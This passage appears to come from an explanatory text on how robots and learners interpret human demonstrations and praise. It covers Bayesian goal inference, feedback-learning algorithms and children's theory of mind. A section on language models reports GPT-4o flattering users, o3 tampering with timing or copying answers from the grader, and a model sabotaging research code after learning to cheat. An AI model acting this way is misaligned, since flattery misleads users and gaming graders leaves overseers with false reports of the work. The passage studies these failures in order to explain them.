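P(g | d) = P(d | g) P(g) / Σ P(d | g′) P(g′)

The sum runs over all candidate goals g′. If the tutor moves the green block to the blue one, the probability of "blue near green" is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or 0.94. If the tutor moves the blue block, it ends up near both other blocks, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the learner finds out nothing. A naive tutor, who just does the task, makes this move 68% of the time.

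A pedagogical tutor picks the demonstration for what a literal learner will conclude from it. Psychologists first used this idea to model how people teach concepts by example. As Ho and colleagues point out, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both sets of even numbers, but a pupil who sees the first set will probably think that the concept is "the number 2". For demonstrations, their formula is:

P(tutor shows d | g) = P(g | d)^α / Σ P(g | d′)^α

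This time the sum runs over the possible demonstrations d′, and P(g | d) is the probability the literal learner assigns to goal g after seeing demonstration d. The exponent α measures how hard the tutor tries to be clear. When α is 0, the tutor picks a demonstration at random. When it is 1, the tutor picks each demonstration in proportion to P(g | d), and when it is very high, the tutor always picks the clearest one. The formula ignores the effort a demonstration takes, so a real tutor will sometimes choose a less clear one than it predicts.

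When α is 2 and the goal is "blue near green", the squared probabilities are 0.25 for moving blue, 0.879 for moving green and 0.004 for moving red. Dividing each by their sum, 1.133, gives the probability that the pedagogical tutor makes each move. A pragmatic learner then applies Bayes' rule again, using these probabilities in place of the naive tutor's.

| Block moved | Chance that a naive tutor moves it | Literal learner's probability of "blue near green" | Chance that a pedagogical tutor moves it | Pragmatic learner's probability |
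|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Green | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Red | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Nearly all the benefit here comes from the tutor. A learner that picks the likelier goal, and guesses at random when the two are equally likely, is right 64% of the time with a naive tutor and 89% of the time with a pedagogical one. Both kinds of learner make the same guesses, but the pragmatic one is more confident. That confidence is a mistake if the tutor wasn't teaching. When a naive tutor moves the green block, the goal is "blue near red" one time in 16, but the pragmatic learner puts the chance at one in 226.

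The same arithmetic can reproduce rational imitation, and an engineer can build it into a robot whether or not babies imitate this way. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that a person's goal is to light a lamp with their head and 0.8 that it is to light the lamp somehow. It then sees the person light the lamp with their head. Someone with the first goal always uses their head. Someone with the second does so, say, 5% of the time if their hands are free and 90% of the time if they are full. The probability of the first goal therefore rises to 0.83 if the person's hands were free, but only to 0.22 if they were full.

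### How people show and how they do

Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they teach. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online (the researchers dropped one participant for missing data) moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while the others earned one based on how well a partner who did not know where the goal was performed after seeing their moves.

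People could reach the goal up and to the right of the start by going right first or up first. Going right first looks like heading for a different goal in the lower right, so the model predicts that people who are teaching will go up first. People who were teaching chose the more informative route more often, an average of 1.82 times per goal compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task (p < .001). They also swerved more on the way to the lower-right goal, which the model had not predicted.

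The second experiment, with another 60 people, was closer to teaching a rule. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on, which made eight possible combinations. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that a learner would watch them and then have to cross a different grid took detours over several safe colours and went back and forth across them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but still won about as many points in this game.

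Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program. The program assumes that people are simply doing the task, yet it recovered the true rewards better from the teaching routes. A learner can therefore benefit from a good teacher without having a model of how people teach.

### Two robots in a simulator

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested both the tutor's and the learner's side of the exchange with simulated robot arms and three blocks. The 35 possible goals included stacks and pyramids. Both robots used a version of GANGSTR, the block-stacking agent from the checklist.

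The researchers trained the tutor first. A naive tutor learned only to reach every goal. A pedagogical tutor also applied Bayes' rule to its movements after each successful attempt to infer which goal they suggested, using its own policy to supply P(d | g), the probability of the demonstration given the goal. It received an extra reward of 1 if the most probable goal was the one it had been pursuing, which encouraged movements that reveal the goal. The researchers then tested the tutors on pairs of goals that one demonstration could satisfy together. The naive tutor's demonstrations were ambiguous in 64% of these cases and the pedagogical tutor's in 9%.

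The learner then went through the following steps many times:

1. The tutor picks a goal and demonstrates it without naming it.
2. The learner infers the goal by Bayes' rule, again using its own policy.
3. The tutor tells it whether it is right. If so, the learner keeps the demonstration to train on.
4. The learner tries to reach the goal it inferred, and trains on that attempt too.

The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call "pragmatic" gets an extra reward whenever it can infer its own goal from its own successful attempt. Unlike the pragmatic learner in the block example, it has no model of the tutor and does not reason about why the tutor chose one demonstration over another. It learns to behave more distinctively for each goal, and because it interprets others' behavior by comparing it with its own, it also gets better at inferring the tutor's goals.

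In the results table, "inferred" is how often the learner identified the goal of a new demonstration, "reached" is how often it could achieve a goal, and the combined score is the product of the two.

| Tutor and learner | Inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Combined, 100 per goal | Combined, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
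| Naive, "pragmatic" | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, "pragmatic" | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, improving the learner helped much more than improving the tutor. The learner discards demonstrations whose goal it guesses wrong, so each wrong guess leaves it with less data. With 1,000 per goal, even the tutor and learner without either improvement did well, and improving the tutor helped slightly more than improving the learner.

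The result is clear in simulation, but "few demonstrations" here means 3,500 in total, far more than a human tutor would give. With only 10 per goal, none of the pairs mastered all the goals. The two robots also had identical bodies, so the learner could infer the tutor's goal from what its own goal would have been if it had made the same movements. A human hand moves differently from a gripper, so a robot would need a separate model of how people move to interpret a person's demonstration.

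### When the tutor may not be teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue against building robots that assume people choose their demonstrations carefully, even if good tutors do. Their reason is that a robot often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. The robot sees the person take the pavement. With even odds beforehand, a literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person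 was only walking home, the pragmatic robot may have inferred a rule that doesn't exist.

Milli and Dragan's theorem covers any situation in which tutor and learner share the same payoff, such as how well the robot does the task or how accurately it infers the goal. Writing U(tutor, learner) for this payoff, they prove that:

U(pedagogical, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogical, literal) ≥ U(naive, literal) ≥ U(naive, pragmatic)

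The proof has three steps, each true by definition. A pragmatic learner is the best response to a pedagogical tutor, so a literal learner can't do better with that tutor. A literal learner does at least as well with a pedagogical tutor as with a naive one. And a literal learner is the best response to a naive tutor, so a pragmatic learner can't do better with that tutor. The tutor can be imperfect, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse for a literal learner.

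So a literal learner with a pedagogical tutor never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a naive one. The literal learner's worst case is also better. But the theorem doesn't show that the literal learner does better on average, which depends on how many tutors teach deliberately and how serious each kind of mistake is.

The human data support the pragmatic learner less than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan reused the coloured-tile routes from Ho and colleagues' second experiment and had both kinds of robot guess which colours were safe. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were just doing the task. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when simulated teachers who followed the formula replaced the people.

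Part of the reason is that real people don't follow the formula consistently. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They say this explains only part of the gap, since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

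A model that is better at predicting what people do can be worse at inferring what they want. When researchers gave the robot a mixture of the two models, it predicted people's moves far better, but its guesses about their goals did not improve. A model might, for instance, gain most of its accuracy on moves whose meaning is already obvious. Only the ambiguous moves matter for inferring a goal, and the model could predict those less accurately than a cruder one would. Engineers therefore have to test whether such a model recovers the right goal.

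### The case for reading more into it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal learners have a failure of their own. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

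Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for shape A. A person who wants A puts a block at the side. Someone who wants B and is just doing the task would do the same half the time, so the literal robot's probability for A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one-third. It puts the last block on top and completes B. Putting a block on top to get the robot's attention would also spoil A. Whenever the robot starts below one-third, a person who wants A can't get it, however sensibly they act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning the person can't correct it, at least in the short term.

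A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wants B would put the block on top, because even a literal robot would then understand. So a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step if each goal has its own signal, the person loses nothing by signalling, and the person is almost perfectly rational. They tested the method only in calculations on this example, with no human participants.

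Their example also shows what the choice between the two robots depends on. If 20% of people want A and 80% want B, the robots complete the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person just does the task | 80% | 60% |
| Person signals the goal | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse than the literal robot with people who want B and happen to start at the side, but it does better overall if more than half of people signal. At the 70% that Milli and Dragan found among people who were trying to teach, it would average 88%. The literal robot has the better worst case, as their theorem requires, but it gets its 80% by never building shape A, so it fails everyone who wants that shape. Engineers should consider this before calling it the safe choice.

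By default, agents built on language models do the opposite and readily fill in what a speaker probably meant. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three of them with a speaker who meant instructions literally. Even when feedback suggested that reading more into the instructions was probably a mistake, Claude still did so in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some people did this too. Such an agent needs help to take a particular user's instructions more literally.

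### Choosing how to interpret a tutor

For a robot that learns from ordinary users, the sensible default is to interpret demonstrations literally and for designers to focus on getting better ones. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, people demonstrated more clearly when they knew that a learner would watch them and then face a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. A household robot can easily tell its owner that it is watching to learn, and the owner also benefits from teaching it well because the robot becomes more useful.

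The robot can start to read more into a tutor's demonstrations once it has evidence that this tutor chooses them to teach. In the block example, a pedagogical tutor moves the telling block 78% of the time and a naive one 30%. If the father moves it three times in a row, and the robot later confirms what he wanted each time, the odds that he is pedagogical rather than naive rise about 17-fold. The pedagogical cues discussed earlier can add to this evidence. A more realistic model of people brought no gain in Milli and Dragan's test, so the designer should check that the adjustment helps the robot infer the correct goal more often.

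Even then, the robot should be slow to infer a lasting rule from something the tutor did not do. The father may have stayed off the grass because the pavement was closer. Separately, he may be wrong about the task.

When two goals remain plausible and a mistake would be serious, the robot can seek more evidence instead of thinking harder about the same demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the fact that a demonstration can reveal a lot about one aspect of a task and very little about another. The robot explains which aspect is unclear and asks for a further demonstration of it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot instead picks actions that will make the person's next move more revealing. With three blocks on the floor, for example, the robot could pull the red and green blocks apart so that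 the next time the father moves the blue one, he has to choose between them. The method still needs a hand-written list of possible goals and assumes that the person doesn't change their mind.

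## Interpreting praise and criticism

When the daughter puts the big block at the bottom, her father says "good". She may enjoy the praise and want to hear it again, or she may conclude that big blocks go at the bottom. Either way she will probably put the big block at the bottom next time, so the difference is easy to overlook. It matters for a robot because a robot that works to collect praise may never finish the pyramid.

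Evaluative feedback is psychologists' term for a positive or negative response to what a learner did. A learner can treat it as a reward to maximise, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or as a message about what the tutor wants.

### A loop that pays

Suppose the pyramid needs three blocks. The father gives the robot +1 each time it puts a block in place and -0.5 each time it takes one off, and the lesson ends when the pyramid is complete. A robot that builds it straight away scores 3. But once two blocks are in place, the robot gains 0.5 each time it takes one off and puts it back. If the lesson has no time limit, a robot that maximises its total never places the third block. If it plans for a limit of 20 moves, it takes a block off and puts it back eight times, then completes the pyramid on move 19 with a total of 7.

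Discounting later rewards doesn't reliably prevent looping. Starting from two blocks, looping forever is worth (γ - 0.5)/(1 - γ²), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 that is 2.1, compared with 1 for finishing. Looping is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.82.

The father could break the loop by giving more than 2.1 for the last block, but with γ at 0.99 he would have to give about 25. He could also take away as much for removing a block as he gives for placing one. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains that an automated tutor can avoid loops this way, by making sure the learner never gains by returning to where it was. A person would have to watch for every possible detour and decide on the spot how much to take away for it.

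If the robot treats feedback as a judgement of the action, the father doesn't have to change anything. "Good" means that placing a block was right in that situation, and "no" means that removing one was wrong. The robot doesn't add up the praise and criticism, so it has no total to increase by removing a block and placing it again. With two blocks in place, it has already learned that removing one is wrong, so it tries placing the third.

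### Training virtual dogs

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested which kind of learner people expect. They asked 39 people online to train cartoon dogs to cross a three-by-three grid to a house, staying on a path and out of the garden. Each person saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (-1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

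The researchers compared two model learners. The reward-maximising learner values an action a in situation s by the feedback f it brings plus the best it can get afterwards:

Q(s, a) = f + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The other learner, which later work calls action-signalling, considers every possible policy the tutor might be teaching (2,592 of them on this grid). It raises the probability of those that fit the feedback so far:

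P(policy | history) ∝ P(policy) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, policy)

Praise is likely under a policy that would have chosen the step the dog took, and punishment is likely under one that would not.

A dog can walk up the path, cut through the garden and return to the start in six steps. People's feedback for this loop totalled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that maximised reward could gain by repeating the loop. People could have seen this problem, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four instances of praise to no feedback at all. Only one person gave feedback in a pattern that suited a reward maximiser.

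*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported these results again with several new experiments. One tested whether people had mixed two kinds of feedback, since a shock seems more like a reinforcer and a scolding more like a message. Forty people used a scale with only physical feedback and forty used one with only words. The results were nearly the same, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second creating a loop of actions that earns net positive reward.

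The theory does not explain everything people did. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Neither model predicts this. With such feedback, a dog could earn endless praise by walking back and forth. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house.

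People also give less praise as a learner improves. When 37 people trained a single dog that seemed to get better over a week, the loop's value was still +0.67 on the last day. When 41 other people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row, the value fell to +0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the reinforcement view, because someone managing incentives would also cut praise. But people cut it slowly and were still praising every correct step at the end.

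In the last three experiments, each with 180 people, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six programs maximised reward and two used action-signalling. People taught all of them to stay on the path. The action-signalling programs usually learned to enter the house too, while the reward maximisers often stayed outside collecting praise. People did not respond by praising the intermediate steps less. The same thing happened when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old named Alex on the way to the bathroom. A simulated tutor that rewarded only reaching the goal and punished wrong turns could teach all six programs, so the reward maximisers could learn the task but failed because people's feedback did not suit them.

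These were short games with imaginary pupils. They show how people teach, which is what a designer needs to know here, but they don't show how children learn.

### What children make of praise and punishment

Children can keep up a praised behaviour after the praise stops, which suggests that they do more than collect praise. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. In another study, an adult praised or scolded boys aged eight to eleven for donating their winnings, and two weeks later the praised boys still donated more than the scolded boys. Habit might explain part of this, but a learner that only sought praise and kept recalculating its rewards would have stopped.

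Children also consider how informative praise is. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed 40 four- and five-year-olds two teachers assessing another child's tracings. One praised only the good tracings and the other praised all of them. Each teacher then praised one of the participant's own tracings, which was hidden in an envelope. Asked which was their best, 72.5% of the children chose the one praised by the selective teacher. They might have just preferred the teacher who praised less often, so in a further experiment with 23 four-year-olds, the second teacher praised equally rarely but only the bad tracings. This time 74% chose the tracing praised by the accurate teacher. A learner that treats all praise as the same reward would have no reason to prefer either tracing.

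Praise can also carry messages that the tutor didn't intend. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* reports that people who hear an act praised infer that it is uncommon and not required. A child praised for sharing might therefore conclude that sharing is optional. In *You did incredibly well!*, inflated praise from a teacher could make a pupil seem less clever but more hardworking than a classmate with the same score. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* tested 52 children with stories about failing at a puzzle. Compared with no feedback, insincere praise improved their mood and their rating of their own performance but lowered their motivation, so a tutor who looked only at their mood would think the praise had worked.

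A child who is punished without being told why has a lot to work out. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a mother punishes a toddler for climbing on a chair because from there he could reach the counter and a shiny butcher's knife on it. If he understands the punishment as a message about his plan, he can infer that the counter and the knife are also forbidden; otherwise, he may learn only to avoid that chair. The inference would be much easier if his mother also told him that the knife is sharp.

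Mothers' diaries suggest that reasons help. For four weeks, forty mothers recorded how they dealt with toddlers' fighting and disobedience. The next fight came an average of 20 waking hours after punishment combined with reasoning, compared with about nine after punishment or reasoning alone. The mothers chose when to use each response, so the incidents may have differed in other ways.

Ho and colleagues also report that four- and five-year-olds can follow their mother's rules when she is away, and do so more when her feedback has been mild and sparse. Children who need constant reward and punishment to do the task don't follow the rules in her absence. Children whose parents punish mainly by force often break more rules away from home, perhaps because they have learned when someone is likely to punish them. Rewards can also weaken a child's own interest in an activity.

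What a learner infers from punishment also depends on what the learner thinks of the punisher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, modelled what adults infer when they see an authority punish someone. From the same punishment, one observer may conclude that the act was wrong and another that the authority is not legitimate, and both can be reasoning sensibly. A robot that treats "no" as a message needs some idea of why its tutor might say it.

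### How algorithms interpret feedback

Early programs treated people's feedback as a reward, like points in a game. One of them, Cobot, learned from several users in an online chat room. As Ho and colleagues explain, people often stop giving feedback once a learner has succeeded. If the program counts silence as a reward of zero, it lowers its estimate of the successful action's value and unlearns what they taught it.

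**TAMER**, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) points out that this choice is myopic, meaning that it ignores later feedback. TAMER therefore avoids the loop of removing and replacing a block to collect more praise. With two blocks in place, it compares +1 for placing the third with -0.5 for removing one, so it places the third. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains why ignoring later feedback is reasonable. TAMER assumes that the tutor has a desired policy in mind and gives feedback that already takes the action's future consequences into account.

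TAMER also assumes that feedback does not depend on how good the learner is. People break this assumption whenever they praise a beginner for something they would expect from an expert. If the father's praise for the same correct move drops from 0.5 to 0.1 as the robot improves, TAMER rates the move lower.

**COACH**, the method introduced in the 2017 paper, interprets feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action was than what the learner usually does. Suppose that a correct placement is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. For a robot that gets it right half the time, the advantage is +0.5 for a correct placement and -0.5 for a wrong one. Once it gets it right 90% of the time, a correct placement deserves only +0.1 and a mistake -0.9. COACH uses these signals to change the policy directly:

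θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy π, α is the learning rate and f is the feedback. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more likely in state s. When f is 0, θ doesn't change, so a tutor can stop praising the agent without undoing what it has learned.

To give this kind of feedback, the tutor has to track the learner's level. People can do this, at least in simple tasks. In the experiment with the improving dog, their ratings of its ability correlated with its true ability at about 0.95. They were much worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (a correlation of 0.44). Real tutors probably also mix several kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can learn poorly from each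 of three kinds, in which people give rewards, judge actions or signal advantages. It also proves that a modified version converges for all three.

**Policy shaping** treats "good" and "bad" as fallible votes on whether an action was right. If C is the chance that a vote is correct and Δ is the number of positive votes minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is right is:

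P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 - C)^Δ)

With C at 0.7, one "good" gives 0.7 and three give 0.93, while one "bad" gives 0.3. The learner multiplies this value by the probability that it would choose the action based on its own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This lets it learn from the tutor and the environment at the same time. The method assumes that the tutor's errors are independent, which isn't quite true, because someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again.

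In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues trained a learner using feedback from 26 volunteers, who judged moves in videos of Pac-Man. On the harder board, the learner averaged 413 points with feedback from people, 372 with feedback from a simulated expert that knew one winning strategy, and 354 with no feedback. The researchers had expected the expert to teach better than people. But the expert criticised good moves that differed from its own, while people could accept several ways of winning.

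According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of methods that learn from human feedback is the recognition that this feedback isn't an ordinary reward. The survey still classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback. COACH and policy shaping instead use the feedback to guide the policy.

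### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study gave no response to 30% of the moves. Whether a learner should take silence as approval depends on the tutor. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, sorted 227 trainers by when they usually responded:

| Trainer usually responds to | Number of trainers | Silence suggests |
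|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect actions | 93 | little |
| Correct actions only | 125 | a mistake |
| Incorrect actions only | 6 | a correct action |
| Neither | 3 | little |

Their method, SABL, includes these habits in its calculation. Let ε be the chance that the tutor misjudges an action, μ⁺ the chance that they stay silent when they think it correct, and μ⁻ the chance that they stay silent when they think it wrong. Then:

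P(silence | correct) = (1 - ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 - ε)μ⁻

Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the father praises good moves but rarely criticises bad ones, so that μ⁺ is 0.1 and μ⁻ is 0.9. He is then silent after 18% of correct moves and 82% of wrong ones. If the robot initially gave a move a 0.5 probability of being correct, his silence lowers that probability to 0.18. If the father instead speaks up mostly about mistakes, so that μ⁺ is 0.9 and μ⁻ is 0.1, his silence raises it to 0.82.

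In a game where people taught a dog to chase rats, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numbers. A later version, I-SABL, infers the tutor's habits during the lesson from how they respond to moves already known to be right or wrong. In a separate study, I-SABL learned the task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

Cederborg and colleagues got the opposite result about silence. Their learner did best when it interpreted silence as approval, even after the researchers had told the tutors that silence would mean disapproval. But the videos showed mostly sensible play, so any rule that counted the moves in them as good had an advantage. A robot that has just started learning makes mostly wrong moves, so its tutor's silence is weaker evidence that a move was good. Inferring each tutor's habits, as I-SABL does, is safer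 than building in either interpretation of silence.

### Language models and approval

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes TAMER as the inspiration for a 2017 method of learning from human preferences. Much of the training of language models uses the same idea. People compare two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

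P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Another language model can compare the answers instead of people, and for code or mathematics an automatic test can supply the reward.

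Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses feedback both as evidence and as a goal. The reward model is trained on raters' comparisons as evidence of what people want, but the next stage trains the agent to maximise the model's score as if it were what they want. This works as long as raters prefer what actually serves them and the score stays accurate for answers unlike those they rated.

Suppose a father on the sofa can see only the front of the pyramid a robot is building. A complete pyramid takes the robot ten moves and a convincing front takes four, and he says "good" to either. A robot that seeks his approval builds only the front, because it gets the same praise sooner. The problem gets worse if the robot predicts his reaction more accurately, because it can then work out exactly how much he will fail to notice.

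Chat assistants trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users probably rated responses sincerely, but people often like being agreed with.

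Automatic graders can also miss cheating. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated when asked to make a program run faster. It interfered with the timing or took the finished answer from the grading program instead of computing it. When the researchers asked o3 whether the user wanted this, it said no.

### What a communicative reading would fix

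Treating feedback as a message removes loops and stops a learner from abandoning a skill because the praise has ended. It can also help with the fake pyramid, but only if the robot considers what the father can see. Suppose the robot starts out 95% sure that he wants a complete pyramid. He would praise a convincing front whether he wanted the whole pyramid or only the front, so his "good" is not evidence for either, and the robot should remain 95% sure. Policy shaping with a fixed C would go wrong here by counting the "good" as evidence for building only the front.

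Interpreting feedback correctly helps less with flattery. If a user sincerely prefers an answer that agrees with them, the learner may understand their praise perfectly and still learn to flatter them. To do better, the learner has to distinguish what the user enjoys hearing from what they are trying to achieve, and a thumbs-up provides very little evidence about the user's goal.

A learner may also understand the message but not act on it. METR's evidence suggests that o3 could tell what the user wanted and cheated anyway. Ho and colleagues rule out this problem in the models in their dog experiments by assuming that the action-signalling learner always does what it believes the tutor wants. A designer who trains a language model by reward can't assume this, because the training strengthens whatever scored well, including successful cheating.

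What a model learns from a reward may depend on its instructions. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated on them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that explaining a bad reward can limit the damage it does, but developers still have to fix the grader to stop the cheating.

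## Judging what the tutor knows and how far to trust it

While the father is making coffee, the daughter's brother takes the biggest block out of the box and kicks it under the sofa. The father comes back and says "fetch the big one from the box". A robot that takes the request literally will bring the biggest block still in the box, which is the wrong one. If it remembers that the father was out of the room when the brother moved the block, it can work out that he wants the one under the sofa. The robot can still learn from him how to build a pyramid, because he is only wrong about where the block is.

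To respond well, the robot needs to estimate the father's goal, what he knows, and what he believes about the robot. Psychologists call the ability to reason about such things in others theory of mind. The father's beliefs about the robot are easy to leave out. If he thinks the robot already knows that cracked blocks break, he won't mention the crack, and his silence doesn't mean that the block is safe. He may also demonstrate something the robot learned weeks ago because he thinks it knows nothing, and a robot that expects every lesson to contain something new will look for a new lesson where there is none.

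### How children come to understand beliefs

The usual test resembles the scene with the sofa. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's version, Jill puts a toy in a drawer, and it is moved to a cupboard while she is away. Children are asked where she will look for it. Young children say the cupboard, because the toy is there, while older children say the drawer, because Jill thinks it is still there.

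Zimmer (2025) reviews the results in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. In the first experiment of this kind, in 1983, none of the three-year-olds passed. A 2001 meta-analysis found that fewer than 20% of children answered correctly at two and a half, and about half did at three and a half. *Actions do not speak louder than words* calls the change at around four highly replicable, and notes that children begin to pass different tests of the same ability at about the same time, even when the tests look quite unalike.

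Children understand simpler things about minds first. According to Lane (2012), two-year-olds grasp that different people may want different things, and three-year-olds also grasp that people have thoughts and beliefs. Tests on hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe give a consistent order of difficulty:

| What children come to understand, easiest first | What it would let a robot infer |
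|---|---|
| People can want different things | The father wants a pyramid and his daughter wants a castle |
| People can believe different things | He thinks the block is in the box and she thinks it is elsewhere |
| A person can be ignorant of a fact | He did not see where the block went |
| A person can believe something false | He will look for it in the box |
| A person can hide an emotion | He may say "well done" when he is disappointed |

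In China, Japan and Singapore, the second and third steps come in the opposite order, perhaps because parents there talk more about knowing and American parents talk more about thinking. Deaf children with hearing parents follow the usual order but may not finish until adolescence. According to the encyclopedia, this is because they miss their parents' talk about what people think and feel. If so, children get a good part of this ability from conversation, which makes it more plausible that a machine could learn it from text.

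### The dispute over infants

Babies can't answer questions about what someone believes, so researchers watch their eyes. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult who hadn't seen a toy being moved reached for its new hiding place, as if they had expected her to reach for the old one. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance at the place where an adult with a false belief would search. On this evidence, three-year-olds might understand false beliefs but have trouble with the questions used to test them. Critics replied that babies could respond this way by using a much simpler rule, such as "people look for things where they last saw them".

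The 2007 result has not held up well. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it with 48 two- to three-year-olds and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children using the original films, with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half of the children looked towards the place where the adult was about to act. The films apparently don't get children to predict much, so they are a poor test of whether children can predict what someone with a false belief will do.

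A middle position is that toddlers notice whether someone has seen an event but don't represent that person's false beliefs. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) suggest this because the 18-month-olds in their study seemed to have no clear expectation about a person with a false belief. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) suggests that toddlers can represent false beliefs. In three experiments with 118 15-month-olds, two characters each opened a box for a third who wanted a particular toy. The toddlers favoured a character who meant well but had a false belief about which box held the toy. This method relies on small children preferring characters who help. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), a multi-laboratory study using a different scene, found no such preference in babies, with 49.34% choosing the helper.

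ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same baby experiment in many laboratories, tested whether toddlers can make the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse, which hides in one of two boxes and then switches to the other. The bear either watches the switch or has its back turned. The bear then enters a tunnel with two exits, one near each box, and an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at for four seconds.

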